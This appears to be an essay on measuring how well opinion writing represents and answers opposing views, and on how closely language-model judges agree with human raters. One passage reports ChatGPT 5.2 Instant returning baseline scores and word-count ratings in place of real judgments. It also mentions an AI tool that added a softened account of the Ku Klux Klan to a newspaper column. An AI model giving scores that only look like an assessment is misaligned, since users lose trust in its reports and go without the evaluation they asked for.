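Bryan Caplan's ideological Turing test is less demanding, because it requires people to state a view only as well as its supporters do. Caplan proposed it on Econlib (2011) in reply to the economist Paul Krugman, who had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the reverse. Caplan suggested putting himself in a chat room with five liberal social scientists. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians, and Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. He added that a fair comparison has to be between similar people, such as economists with economists.

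A person can pass the test without any sympathy for the view. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* gives the example of Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer in Colorado Springs who convinced Ku Klux Klan members over the phone in 1978 that he was an aspiring white supremacist.

A straw man, in the usual sense, is a distorted version of what an opponent said. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) describes two related tactics. A weak man is the weakest of an opponent's real arguments, which the critic refutes as if it were the best one. A hollow man is a silly position that the critic makes up and attributes to a vaguely defined group. The paper cites a *Wall Street Journal* column in which Peggy Noonan attributes an attitude to "some left-wing men" without identifying anyone who holds it.

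### One passage in three versions

An invented example shows how the possible measures can give different results. A city proposes to charge drivers $10 to enter its center on weekdays. The cleaners' union publishes a statement: "A cleaner who starts at five has no bus to take. Ten dollars is a ninth of what she earns that day. Nor do we like being filmed on the way to work."

Three columnists support the charge. Each begins by saying that traffic in the center moves at walking pace and holds up the buses. They continue as follows:

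- Mention only: "Some people say the charge would be unfair to low-paid workers. Still, the city cannot go on like this."
- Weak objection answered: "The cleaners' union does not like its members 'being filmed on the way to work'. But the cameras would photograph only license plates, and the city would delete the pictures after a day."
- Strongest objection answered: "The cleaners' union says that 'a cleaner who starts at five has no bus to take' and would lose a ninth of her day's pay. The union is right that this would be unfair, so anyone who earns under $20 an hour should be exempt."

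### Counterclaims

The weakest proxy is whether a text contains a counterclaim at all. The judge needs only the text to check this, and all three columns pass.

The proxy does carry some information, because many people cannot state an objection to their own view. Govier describes interviews that the psychologist Deanna Kuhn held with 160 people, aged 14 to 70, about the causes of unemployment, school failure and repeat offending. Half of them could not do it. The proxy probably separates good from bad much less well among professional columnists, who know that they are supposed to mention the other side.

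Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports how often six AI models acknowledged opposing perspectives in their answers. Anthropic gave each model 1,350 paired requests on 150 political topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The criterion covers "however" and "although" statements as well as direct presentation of opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 met it in 46% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35% (Anthropic first published 28% and corrected it 11 days later), xAI's Grok 4 in 34% and Meta's Llama 4 in 31%. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met it less often.

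Llama 4 acknowledged the other side more often than Gemini did, but it scored lower on Anthropic's main measure, which is whether a model gives both sides equally good help (66% versus 97%). A model can mention the other side in every answer and still write better essays for one party. It can also write equally good one-sided essays for both parties, which is reasonable when users ask for persuasive essays. These results support Anthropic's choice to treat opposing perspectives as a secondary measure.

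In a column, the proxy also fails on hollow men, which are invented views attributed to unnamed opponents. It counts "Some people say the charge is a plot to abolish cars" as a counterclaim even if nobody has said it. A judge can catch this only if it has information about what opponents have said, either from its training or from documents supplied with the column.

### Rebuttals

The next proxy is whether the writer answers the counterclaim. The judge again needs only the text, but has to work out which sentences respond to which claim. The column that only mentions low-paid workers continues, "Still, the city cannot go on like this". The word list in *ExecRubrics* would pick up the "still", although the sentence doesn't mention low-paid workers.

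A writer can also answer an objection with a concession. Govier's Good Case allows a writer either to rebut an objection or to change the position in light of it. The columnist who exempts low-paid workers changes the position, and this is arguably the best response of the three. If the rubric says "refutes the counterargument", a judge that applies it literally may give this response no credit. A better criterion would be "answers the objection or changes the proposal to meet it".

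Political scientists have a scale that deals with some of this. In *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003), Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues introduced the Discourse Quality Index, a scheme for coding speeches in parliament. One of its scales covers counterarguments:

| Code | How the speaker treats counterarguments |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores them |
| 1 | Acknowledges them but disparages them |
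| 2 | Acknowledges them without positive or negative comment |
| 3 | Acknowledges them and explicitly values them |

The scale measures respect more than reasoning. A speaker who calls an objection "important and thoughtful" but never answers it gets a 3, while one who refutes it completely but calls it foolish gets a 1. Coders also need context to assign the lowest code, since a speaker can only ignore counterarguments that exist. In a parliament, coders can find them in the other speeches, but a judge given only a single column needs another source for them.

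### Answers that meet the objection

A stronger proxy is whether the answer addresses the objection that the writer raised. In an example from *Don't Feed The Trolls*, someone proposes amending the American Philosophical Association's expensive system of job interviews at its conference, and the reply is that completely abandoning the system would be undesirable. This reply rebuts a different proposal from the one that was made.

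Here the judge has to compare two passages and decide whether the second, if true, would weaken the first. In the congestion example, the answer about license plates addresses the complaint about filming. If the cameras also record faces, the answer is false but still relevant, and only a judge with access to the city's plans would discover the error.

This proxy also depends on how the writer words the objection. A writer can make an objection easier to answer by stating it weakly, then answer that weaker version in full. From the text alone, this looks the same as a good answer to an objection that was weak to begin with.

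Some scales combine the quality of the answers with the choice of objections. An influential 2017 taxonomy by Henning Wachsmuth and others sorts argument quality into 15 notions, ranging from logical cogency through rhetorical effectiveness to dialectical reasonableness. One of the dialectical notions is "global sufficiency", which argumentation has if it adequately rebuts the counterarguments that one can anticipate. This is close to Govier's Good Case, but a writer can't tell from a low rating whether an answer was poor or an objection was missing. The definition also leaves unclear who should be able to anticipate the counterarguments.

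### Coverage of the strongest objections

One way to make the anticipating explicit is to write the objections down before anyone scores the column. Coverage is then the weighted share of this reference list that the text answers:

coverage = sum of (weight × credit) / sum of weights

Credit is 1 for an objection that the text answers, 0 for one that it doesn't, and something in between for a partial answer. For the congestion charge, an editor might draw up this list:

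| Objection | Weight |
|---|---|
| The charge is unfair to low-paid workers | 4 |
| Traffic will move to streets just outside the center | 3 |
| Shops in the center will lose customers | 2 |
| The cameras invade privacy | 1 |

The column that answers the privacy objection has a coverage of 1/10, or 0.1. The column that exempts low-paid workers scores 0.4. If its writer added that the city should watch for extra traffic on nearby streets, a judge might give half credit for the traffic objection, and coverage would rise to 0.55. The column that only mentions low-paid workers scores 0, but it would score 0.4 if mentions earned full credit, so anyone who publishes a coverage score has to state which rule they used.

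Coverage is better at detecting weak men than any other proxy that doesn't involve asking people. *Don't Feed The Trolls* describes a critic of locally grown food who refutes the claim that it saves fuel and declares the whole movement "loco". The movement's supporters also argue that local food needs less petroleum-based fertilizer and sustains local farms. The critic answers only one of these three reasons, so coverage is one third if they have equal weight.

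The main difficulty is that coverage depends on who writes the list. Suppose shopkeepers write it and give the loss of customers a weight of 6, extra traffic nearby a 2, and low-paid workers and privacy a 1 each. The column about low-paid workers and the column about cameras now have the same coverage, 0.1, although neither text has changed.

Even when all objections have equal weight, whoever lists them can influence the score by how they divide them. The column about low-paid workers answers one of four objections and scores 0.25. If someone splits that objection into two, one about the lack of early buses and one about the share of a day's pay, the column answers two of five and scores 0.4.

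Each possible author of the list has a weakness. Columnists would choose objections they can answer, and opponents might list everything they can think of. A language model can draft a list in seconds, but *Argument Collapse* suggests it would miss some of the main arguments people make. It might work to have a model collect objections from published criticism and then ask opponents what is missing. The list also needs a date, so that columnists don't lose points for objections nobody had raised when they wrote, such as Govier's new objection on December 1.

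Objections could be weighted by Govier's two marks of significance. An editor would rate from 0 to 1 how much damage the objection would do if it were correct, and estimate the share of the audience that takes it seriously. Multiplying the two would give a weight of zero to a fatal objection that no reader has heard of. Taking the higher of the two would avoid this and is closer to Govier's view, since writers would also have to answer an objection that they find silly but their readers take seriously.

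Coverage also favors long texts. A book on congestion charging can answer 30 objections, but a column has room for two or three. Scores for columns would be easier to compare if they counted only the top few objections on the list.

### Quotations and summaries

A judge with access to the opponents' writing can also check whether a text represents them accurately. Ordinary software can check whether a quotation matches word for word. To check a summary, a model has to break it into separate claims and decide whether the source supports each one.

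Both columns that quote the cleaners' union pass this check, because the phrase about being filmed and the line about the five o'clock start are both in the statement. But someone who read only the column about cameras would think the union was mainly worried about privacy. That column contains a weak man, even though its quotation is accurate. Like Forethought's highlighting, this check can't catch omissions, so it works best alongside coverage.

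Steelmanning causes the opposite problem. A writer who improves an opponent's argument produces a summary that doesn't match the source, so a strict judge will mark it down, sometimes rightly. *Don't Feed The Trolls* calls such an improved argument an "iron man" and shows how it can mislead. The Republican politician Eric Cantor denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing that taxes were lower overall after Reagan's presidency, a different and much more defensible claim. Presenting it as Cantor's own made the interviewer, who had her facts right, look dishonest.

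Writers can avoid this by presenting what the union said separately from a stronger version of it. A judge can then check the first for accuracy and the second for strength.

Many positions have no official text to check an essay's description against. Unlike a union, "people who dislike the charge" don't publish statements as a group, and a writer can nearly always find one of them who said something foolish.

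### Acceptance by opponents

The strongest proxy is whether opponents accept the essay's description of them, and it is the only one that applies Rapoport's first rule directly. The judge has to be a group of those opponents or a model that can predict what they would say.

CHAI, a center at Berkeley, proposes asking people on each side whether an AI answer fairly represents their view among others, rather than whether it is the answer they want.

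A fair text can still get low approval. On very divisive topics, people see even careful and balanced reporting as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. CHAI thinks the best possible answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might get only 20% approval from each side. An approval rate is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the rate for another text on the same topic.

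Brand and two colleagues show how much the standard of comparison affects whether people seem to represent their opponents well. They asked 600 people in the UK to give reasons for and against their own position on veganism, Brexit or Covid-19 vaccines. People who held the opposing position then rated how far they agreed with the reasons against the writer's position, without knowing who had written them. When passing required a rater to agree or strongly agree, only 32% of the reasons vegans gave against veganism passed. But non-vegans also gave one another's reasons middling ratings. When the standard was the average rating for reasons written by non-vegans, 71% of the vegans' attempts passed. By that standard, the rate was about 65% on Brexit and 54% on vaccines.

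The researchers removed sarcasm and insults before anyone rated the reasons, so their results measure only whether people know what their opponents think. A columnist who knows this can still write about opponents with contempt.

Results from American studies seem to conflict on how well people can represent their political opponents. Experimental History reports a 2019 experiment in which 902 Democrats and Republicans wrote at least 100 words on why they belonged to their party, with half of them pretending to belong to the other one. Another 746 people tried to spot the fakes and did no better than chance. Yeomans (2022), in *The straw man effect*, asked supporters and opponents of ObamaCare for the most common arguments on both sides, and found that their ability to simulate their opponents was limited. Their imitations were generally less extreme than the real arguments.

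The difference may come from the topic or the task, as Experimental History suggests. For scoring, it matters more that readers in both studies were bad at telling real statements from imitations. Software found differences between real statements and imitations in both studies, and a statistical model in the party experiment identified real and fake statements correctly about 70% of the time. So readers may accept a description that differs from what supporters say in ways they don't notice.

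The test is also easy to pass with a short statement, and most columns give their opponents a sentence or two. One reader of Experimental History pointed out that anyone can write "I am a Republican", and that a real Turing test allows follow-up questions.

Experimental History also tested a language model as the reader. In May 2024, the paid version of ChatGPT was even more likely than people to classify statements as real, including an obvious parody of a Democrat. Current models are far more capable, but they would still need to be checked against real opponents.

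Opponents' acceptance of a description can mislead in other ways, too. Opponents may approve of an iron man because it flatters them. If they know that their answers affect a columnist's score, they may call every description unfair. Someone also has to decide who the opponents are. The cleaners' union and the shopkeepers both oppose the congestion charge, and a description that satisfies one may annoy the other. CHAI thinks it may be practical to consult as few as three to five groups on any question.

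### The three columns scored

The table applies every measure to the three columns. The approval figures are invented, and the global sufficiency ratings, from 1 to 3, are one reasonable reading.

| Measure | Mention only | Weak objection answered | Strongest objection answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a counterclaim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acknowledges opposing perspectives (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
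| Answers the counterclaim | No | Yes | Yes, by changing the proposal |
| Answer meets the objection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Discourse Quality Index, 0 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Global sufficiency, 1 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Coverage, editor's list | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Quotations match the source | None to check | Yes | Yes |
| Union members who call it fair | 40% | 15% | 70% |

The column that exempts low-paid workers scores at least as high as the other two on every row. The other two are harder to rank. A judge that looks for rebuttals scores the column about cameras higher. Union members would probably prefer the one that mentions low-paid workers and moves on, because it at least names their main complaint. Averaging the rows would hide this disagreement, and the average would depend on how many rows were about rebuttals.

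### Fair, persuasive and wrong

None of these measures shows whether the congestion charge is a good idea, because a writer can describe opponents accurately, answer their best objection and still be wrong. The column that proposes exempting low-paid workers would get the same scores even if traffic in the center moved freely, or if the exemption covered so many drivers that the charge had no effect.

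Caplan argues that a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it accurately and still reject it. He says this criterion is imperfect, and the party experiment suggests that it is weak. In that experiment, Democrats and Republicans could each pass as the other, but they can't both be right where they contradict each other.

Answering objections can also make a text more persuasive whether or not it is right. Daniel O'Keefe's *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999) combined more than 100 comparisons between one-sided messages and messages that included opposing arguments. Messages that raised and refuted opposing arguments were slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones, with an average correlation of about 0.08, roughly the difference between persuading 54% of readers and persuading 46%. Messages that raised opposing arguments without refuting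 them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided ones, with a correlation of about −0.05, except in consumer advertising, where this disadvantage did not appear.

A columnist who wants to persuade therefore has a small incentive to answer objections and a small incentive to leave out any that the column doesn't answer. A score that gives credit for any counterclaim would reward mentioning objections without answering them, which persuades least. A score for rebuttals would reward something that already helps the writer persuade, but the writer may not have the same incentive to answer the strongest objection. O'Keefe compares refuting objections with not refuting them, so the comparison doesn't show whether the column about low-paid workers would persuade more people than the one about cameras.

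### Views that do not merit equal space

The measures also don't determine how much space a view deserves. Forum AI's standard for political answers requires models to steelman each side of a contested issue, but also to be decisive when the evidence is overwhelming. CHAI decides which views to include mainly by how many people hold them or how many they affect. In its example, most answers about the shape of the planet needn't mention the flat-earth view, but an answer to someone who believes it should include the best arguments for it, in the hope that the case for a round earth will prove more convincing.

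These standards conflict when a third of the public holds a false belief. The belief deserves little space if judged by the weight of evidence, but a good deal if judged by the number of believers. Govier takes a middle position, that the writer should answer the belief because the audience takes it seriously but doesn't have to treat it as possibly true. This seems the most sensible rule for persuasive writing.

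Automatically requiring balance can go badly wrong, as when an AI tool at the *Los Angeles Times* added a milder account of the Ku Klux Klan to a column about the group. Giving separate scores for how accurately an essay presents opposing views and how much space it gives them would reduce this risk. For example, a column on vaccines can state the fears of parents who refuse them in one sentence, in words those parents would accept, and spend the rest explaining why they are mistaken.

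## Do models agree with people on how objections are handled?

Models seem to agree with people more about whether a text raises an objection than about how well it answers one. People also disagree with each other about how good the answers are, sometimes so much that there is no clear human standard for a model to match. The studies that score objection handling separately are small, and none tested the strongest models of late 2026.

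### Replies to an AI-written argument

In the Swedish study by Adewumi and colleagues from May 2026, every text was a rebuttal. Students had a chatbot argue for one of four statements, such as that humans are born with a capacity for language, and then wrote a reply of at least 300 words without AI. A teacher, two fellow students and six models from 2025 scored each of the 35 replies. The models were three versions of ChatGPT, Gemini 3, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick.

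The rubric had six criteria, each scored from 1 to 5: focus, logic, sufficient content, style, correctness and references. None of them measured whether the reply answered the chatbot's reasons. A student could ignore those reasons, make a separate case for the opposite view, and still score well.

The AC2 values, 0.33 for five models and 0.17 for Llama, are also less informative than they look. Adewumi and colleagues report a perfect 1 for one set of student reviews, but the student and the teacher disagree on both of the replies whose scores the paper prints. For seven of the eight raters, the published value matches a much simpler calculation, the fraction of the six criteria on which the rater's rounded average equals the teacher's. Two matches out of six gives 0.33. A model could get a perfect 1 by this calculation while ranking the replies in the wrong order.

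ChatGPT 5.2 Instant gave scores without judging the replies. Its scores averaged exactly 4 for focus, logic and style and exactly 3 for correctness. According to its comments, it scored content by word count, scored references by looking for years or links, and gave the other criteria baseline values because deeper judgment "requires human reading". The researchers had uploaded all the replies in one zip file and asked for a spreadsheet. Submitting the replies one at a time might have produced real judgments.

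A judge of objection-handling needs to notice when a reply attacks words the opponent didn't use. In one reply, the student attacked the phrase "too little", which the teacher could not find in the chatbot's argument (the student may have meant "incomplete"). DeepSeek's feedback was that the reply "effectively challenges the nativist position". Gemini rated it too short, although the teacher counted 317 words, and Llama scored it 4 out of 5 for references, although it had none. One reply proves little about these models in general, and nobody had asked them to check for misquotation.

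### Speeches in the House of Commons

*Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (Liu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, tests the component more directly. It compares human and model scores for 200 speeches from the UK House of Commons, each 20 to 200 words long, on public safety topics including policing, surveillance and terrorism. Liu wrote the codebook, and then Liu and a trained collaborator each scored all the speeches without seeing the other's scores.

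They used three scales adapted from the Discourse Quality Index: how well speakers justify their position, how they treat social groups, and how they deal with counterarguments. The last of these has three levels:

- 0: the speaker does not engage with any opposing position.
- 1: the speaker names or quotes an opposing position but dismisses it without a substantive reply.
- 2: the speaker engages with the reasons behind the opposing position.

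The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, released between 2024 and early 2026. Each scored every speech five times on each scale, writing its reasons before the score. Liu took the median of the five scores for each model, then the median across the four models, and resolved ties downwards.

Liu reports agreement as a weighted AC1, which gives partial credit for near misses. Agreement between the two people was 0.78 on justification, 0.94 on respect for groups and 0.48 on counterarguments. The combined models' agreement with Liu was 0.74, 0.89 and 0.48, in the same order. On counterarguments, the individual models' agreement ranged from 0.46 to 0.51 with Liu and from 0.58 to 0.77 with the collaborator.

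The raw scores for counterarguments show the problem better than the coefficients do:

| Rater | Speeches scored 0 | Speeches scored 1 | Speeches scored 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | 101 | 4 | 95 |
| Collaborator | 186 | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 137 | 25 | 38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 107 | 22 | 71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 109 | 50 | 41 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 122 | 61 | 17 |
| Four models combined | 130 | 43 | 27 |

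Liu gave the top score to almost half of the speeches, and the collaborator gave it to two speeches. On 85 speeches, Liu scored 2 and the collaborator scored 0. They had read the same codebook and trained on the same practice transcripts, but Liu gave credit for any substantive engagement with an opposing position, even if the speaker only reframed the issue. The collaborator wanted an explicit rebuttal that named the position.

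The models also disagreed about whether a speaker gets credit for answering an objection that nobody has stated. Liu gave a 2 to one speech, an answer about a separation centre. Haiku also gave it a 2, for "reasoned responses to the underlying objection". Sonnet gave it a 1, and Qwen gave it a 0 because it "does not engage with any opposing position". Columnists often answer unstated objections. For example, a columnist defending a congestion charge might write that the city will delete pictures of license plates after a day, which answers the privacy objection without mentioning it.

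The combined models disagreed with Liu on 110 speeches. In 55 of these, the models scored a counterargument as absent because the speaker had not named an opposing position. In another 25, they gave a 1 because the speaker acknowledged a position without restating and rebutting it. In 28, they scored the speech higher than Liu did, usually because they counted the speaker's own "yes, but" as engagement with an opponent.

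The models matched the collaborator on 67% of speeches and Liu on 45%. Liu suggests that the models followed the codebook as written, while its author had a broader idea in mind. That is plausible, but the prompt also told the models to choose the lower score when unsure, which would push them towards the stricter person's scores. Either way, an editor who writes a rubric for objections should have someone else apply it before trusting a model with it.

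### The published coefficients are too high

Liu concludes that the models can serve as a second coder on counterarguments but should not score them alone. Liu bases the case for a second coder on an equivalence test. Liu decided in advance that a model could stand in for a person if its agreement with Liu was within 0.10 of the agreement between the two people. On counterarguments both figures were 0.48, so the models passed.

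The 0.48 does not follow from the published counts, however. The combined models and Liu gave identical scores to 45% of speeches, scores one level apart to 21.5%, and scores two levels apart to 33.5%. With half credit for a gap of one level, observed agreement is 0.5575. Gwet's standard formula for weighted scores puts chance agreement at 0.466, so the coefficient should be

(0.5575 − 0.466) / (1 − 0.466) = 0.17.

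Dividing the chance term by three reproduces Liu's figure and the published values for the other two pairs of raters on this scale. The discrepancy probably comes from a mistake in the code. With the standard calculation, agreement between the two people is about 0.29 on counterarguments, 0.66 on justification and 0.93 on respect for groups. Agreement is still by far the lowest on counterarguments, but the models' 0.17 is now about 0.12 below the human figure, so they narrowly fail the test.

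Liu had planned to use weighted kappa as the main measure but switched to AC1 because most scores on each scale fell at one level. On counterarguments, weighted kappa is 0.05 between Liu and the collaborator and 0.10 between Liu and the models, and both values follow from the counts. So the models agreed with Liu slightly more than the collaborator did by weighted kappa, but less by AC1. Neither result makes the models a useful substitute for a human scorer, because the two people barely agreed with each other.

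Liu also blames the codebook's wording, not the models. The criticism of the wording is convincing, since no model could have agreed with both people, but the study does not show that the models would do well with clearer wording. Liu proposes rewriting the top level and adding worked examples from the disputed speeches, which would test whether they do.

### What a coefficient of 0.48 means for two essays

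If one column gets a 3 and another gets a 4 for objection-handling on a five-level scale, how likely is it that the second is better, meaning that a very large panel of similar raters would give it the higher average?

We can estimate the answer by treating the coefficient as the correlation between two raters. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one level, and raters' errors are random and independent, a coefficient of 0.48 means that 48% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between columns and 52% is error. The expected real difference is then only 0.48 of a level of the one-level gap.

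The uncertainty around that estimate has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.48 × 0.52), or about 0.71 levels. The expected gap is therefore 0.68 standard deviations above zero, and the column with the 4 has about a 75% chance of being better. The same calculation for other coefficients gives:

| Agreement between raters | Real part of a one-level gap | Chance that the higher-scored column is better | Chance that another rater also prefers it |
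|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.29 levels | 67% | 58% |
| 0.48 | 0.48 levels | 75% | 65% |
| 0.70 | 0.70 levels | 86% | 76% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 levels | 98% | 93% |

(The last column ignores ties, which would be common on a five-level scale.)

At 0.48, the two scores would put the columns in the wrong order about one time in four. A reader would need a gap of about 2.4 levels, more than half the range of the scale, to be 95% confident that one column is better than another. A score like this could help a writer decide which draft to look at again, but it is too imprecise to rank columnists on one column each.

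Averaging several raters would help if their errors were random. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k × 0.48 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.48),

which reaches 0.82 with five raters. Running one model five times does not have this effect. In Liu's study, a model's five scores for counterarguments were unanimous about 69% of the time.

Liu's speeches also show how averaging scores can fail when the errors are not random. In more than 85% of the pairs that match a speech Liu scored 2 with one Liu scored 0, the collaborator gave both speeches a 0. Averaging their scores would give a 1 to the 85 speeches on which they disagreed most. A 1 means that the speaker dismissed an opposing position without a substantive reply, which neither rater thought had happened. In such cases, the raters need to agree on a rule before anyone averages their scores.

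### Finding objections

It should be easier to judge whether a sentence is an objection at all. Takahashi, Onuorah and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Human–AI Collaborative Scoring of Written Arguments*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 25 essays by American fifth-graders. The pupils had read a story in which a boy wins a model-car race with a car he didn't build, and they wrote to their teacher about whether a classmate should tell on him.

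Trained annotators split the essays into single ideas and matched each idea with the one it was aimed at, producing 200 pairs. They labelled each pair as support or objection and recorded whether it concerned the other idea's truth or relevance. For example, one pupil wrote that some people might say "no" because many kids disliked Thomas, and answered that there is no reason to feel sorry for him. The annotators labelled this answer an objection to the other idea's truth.

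GPT-4o labelled the same pairs, first with brief definitions and then with fuller ones, examples and exceptions. The results for objections to an idea's truth were:

| Prompt | Share of the model's objection labels that were right | Share of real objections it found | Published F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief definitions | 89% | 42% | 0.42 |
| Fuller definitions with examples | 63% | 90% | 0.74 |

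F1 is twice the product of the two shares, divided by their sum. For the brief prompt this gives 0.57, so the published 0.42 is probably a mistake and the improvement was smaller than it looks. With the brief prompt, GPT-4o missed most objections. With the fuller one, it found nearly all of them, but more than a third of the sentences it labeled as objections were not objections. A tool built on the fuller prompt would often give writers credit for objections they never raised.

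Takahashi and colleagues think that extreme words such as "never" and "any" caused some of these errors. One pupil wrote that "Thomas never did any of the hard work" and added that Thomas painted and decorated his car. The annotators labelled the second statement as support, because painting is the easy part, but GPT-4o labelled it an objection. A model could make the same mistake with a columnist who writes that "the charge will never hurt the poor, because they don't drive", and give credit for an objection.

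The results would probably be worse on new columns, for two reasons. The annotators had paraphrased the pupils' sentences to make their meaning clear, and GPT-4o's input included these paraphrases. Takahashi and colleagues also wrote the fuller prompt to address confusions they had seen under the brief one, then used it on the same 200 pairs. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may well be less easily misled by single words.

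Models may do better when they have a list of arguments to look for. *Measurement of Critical Thinking*, a conference paper from April 2026, describes a task in which students read seven or eight documents and write an essay about a proposal. The documents contain 30 arguments, half for the proposal and half against. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, a spreadsheet with sample phrases for each argument, taken from 213 earlier essays, and asked it to identify which arguments each of 25 new essays used.

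Claude found more arguments than the human coders did. The researchers had expected this because they had noticed during training that coders tend to miss arguments. They report that Claude's counts correlated better with the higher of two coders' counts than with either coder's, and that the two coders' counts correlated least with each other. This fits their explanation that people overlook arguments, but it is not conclusive, because the higher of two counts may be a less noisy measure than one person's count. Checking the extra arguments by hand would show how many Claude had invented.

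This is close to the first step in measuring coverage, and the result suggests that a model could do that step well if someone else supplies the list of objections. But the study counts an argument as used if the student brings it up at all, so it does not test whether Claude can tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Rating how well writers answer them

The school essays that Peczuh and colleagues used provide such a test, because their counterargument scale runs from no counterargument to effective answers. The graduate students' agreement on this scale was 0.70. Peczuh and colleagues' best model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that they trained on some of the marked essays. On the essays they held back for testing, its agreement with the human ratings was 0.32, less than half the graduate students' figure. The model's agreement varied considerably depending on which essays they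 held back, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

The model gave exactly the human rating 47.1% of the time, its lowest result on any of the six skills. Always choosing the bottom level would be right 46.2% of the time, because that share of all 500 essays contains no counterargument. When the model was wrong, it typically missed by almost two levels out of a possible four. Always choosing the second-lowest level would have produced a smaller average squared error than the model's.

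Peczuh and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to subtle differences between the levels, which are hard to learn from a few hundred essays. A larger model might do better, but they report GPT-5's results only for all six skills combined. Its agreement with people was 0.49 without examples and 0.54 with three examples for each level. Llama scored 0.61 on the same combined measure but 0.32 on counterarguments, so a model can agree with people fairly well overall and still agree poorly on this component.

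Ocampo and colleagues had their models compare pairs of arguments separately on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. Dialectical quality covers whether an argument helps to resolve a disagreement, and rebutting counterarguments is one of its three parts. The best of the 12 models, Llama 70B (2024) with three worked examples in the prompt, agreed with the crowd workers on 53.0% of pairs. Always choosing the first argument would have matched the workers' judgments on 46.8% of pairs, and random guessing on 36.1%.

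Ocampo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.49 for this result and call it moderate. But they also report 0.43 for always choosing the first argument, which would score zero on ordinary kappa, so the 0.49 can't be read as an ordinary kappa. If Llama chose each option about as often as people did, its ordinary kappa would be roughly 0.2. The rankings built from its choices did better because combining many comparisons removes some of the noise.

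Llama's correlations with the human rankings were almost identical for the three kinds of quality (0.47 for logic, 0.48 for rhetoric and 0.47 for dialectic). Ocampo and colleagues take this to mean that the three are equally hard to judge. The model, the crowd workers or both may instead have formed one general impression of each argument and given much the same answer to all three questions. In that case the dialectical score would contain very little information about rebuttals. Comparing the model's three rankings with one another would help to settle this. A more direct test would be to add a good rebuttal to an argument and see whether the dialectical score rises more than the other two.

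*Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on short debate-forum arguments. On global sufficiency, the quality that covers rebuttals, agreement was 0.17 among three experts and 0.27 among students, the joint lowest of the 15 qualities in both groups. When PaLM 2 rated an argument again without giving reasons, it almost always repeated its scores. But its ratings for global sufficiency disagreed systematically with the students', and GPT-3.5's disagreed systematically with the experts'. Both models are long out of date, but newer ones have not resolved the disagreement among human raters.

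A wider comparison offers weak evidence that finding objections is easier than rating answers to them. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 46 tasks. The best model, GPT-4.1 (2025), averaged an F1 of 0.60 on tasks that involve finding the parts of arguments, including judging whether one statement supports or attacks another, and 0.48 on tasks about the quality of arguments. The evidence is weak because these averages combine very different tasks and neither isolates objections.

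### Asking the opponents

None of these studies asked opponents whether a text had represented them fairly. The raters were teachers, fellow students, trained coders and crowd workers. They could say whether a writer had mentioned an objection and perhaps whether the answer was good, but people who hold the objection might have judged both differently. For example, Liu's top score requires a speaker to engage with the opposing side's reasons, but neither coder had to check whether that side would recognize those reasons as its own.

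The nearest evidence comes from work on summaries of public opinion, where LLM judges agreed only weakly with the people whose opinions were summarized. Those summaries were meant to be neutral, but a columnist has a motive to make opponents look weak and may do it in ways that are harder for a model to detect.

A direct test would not take much time. Researchers could take one passage describing the other side from each of 100 columns and ask ten people on that side to rate each passage for fairness. At two minutes a rating, this would take about 33 hours. A model would then predict the average rating for each passage. Researchers would also need to include passages written by the opponents, for comparison, and could ask the columnists' supporters to rate the same passages. If the model's predictions were closer to the supporters' ratings than to the opponents', the model would be a poor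 measure of steelmanning, even if it agreed well with trained coders.

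## Do models agree with people on whole essays and speeches?

Models often agree with people more closely about the overall quality of a text than about how it handles objections. The highest correlations are 0.93 for law exams and 0.76 for a set of blog essays. These are hard to compare, because a correlation also depends on how many people rated each text and how much the texts differed in quality.

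### A blog's review contest

The study closest to public argument is a blogger's experiment from June 2026. On June 5, philosophybear had proposed it in *What if self-promotion didn't matter anymore?*, arguing that recognizing good writing is much easier than producing it, just as an ordinary chess player can recognize grandmaster-level play without being able to match it. If models can recognize good essays, they could find good writers who are bad at promoting themselves.

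Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs contests in which readers score reviews. In 2025 the entries could review anything except a book, and their subjects included North Korea, online casinos and a childhood television set. There were 141 entries, according to *Non-Book Review Contest*, an index page for the blog's archive.

philosophybear used 57 entries, all under 8,000 words. The length limit and one withdrawal removed every winner. That left five finalists, two honorable mentions, 30 others from the top 50, and 20 random entries from further down. The public results don't give the order within the finalists, the honorable mentions or the bottom 20, so philosophybear estimated the correlation with a method that accepts a range of possible ranks for an essay.

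Two Anthropic models, the small Claude Haiku and the larger Claude Opus, read the essays in pairs and scored each from 0 to 10, where 5 meant a typical contest entry. Each essay appeared in ten pairs, five times first and five times second, and its final score was the average of the ten scores. At first, philosophybear had tried asking only which essay was better, but this lost too much information, and the models favored whichever essay came first.

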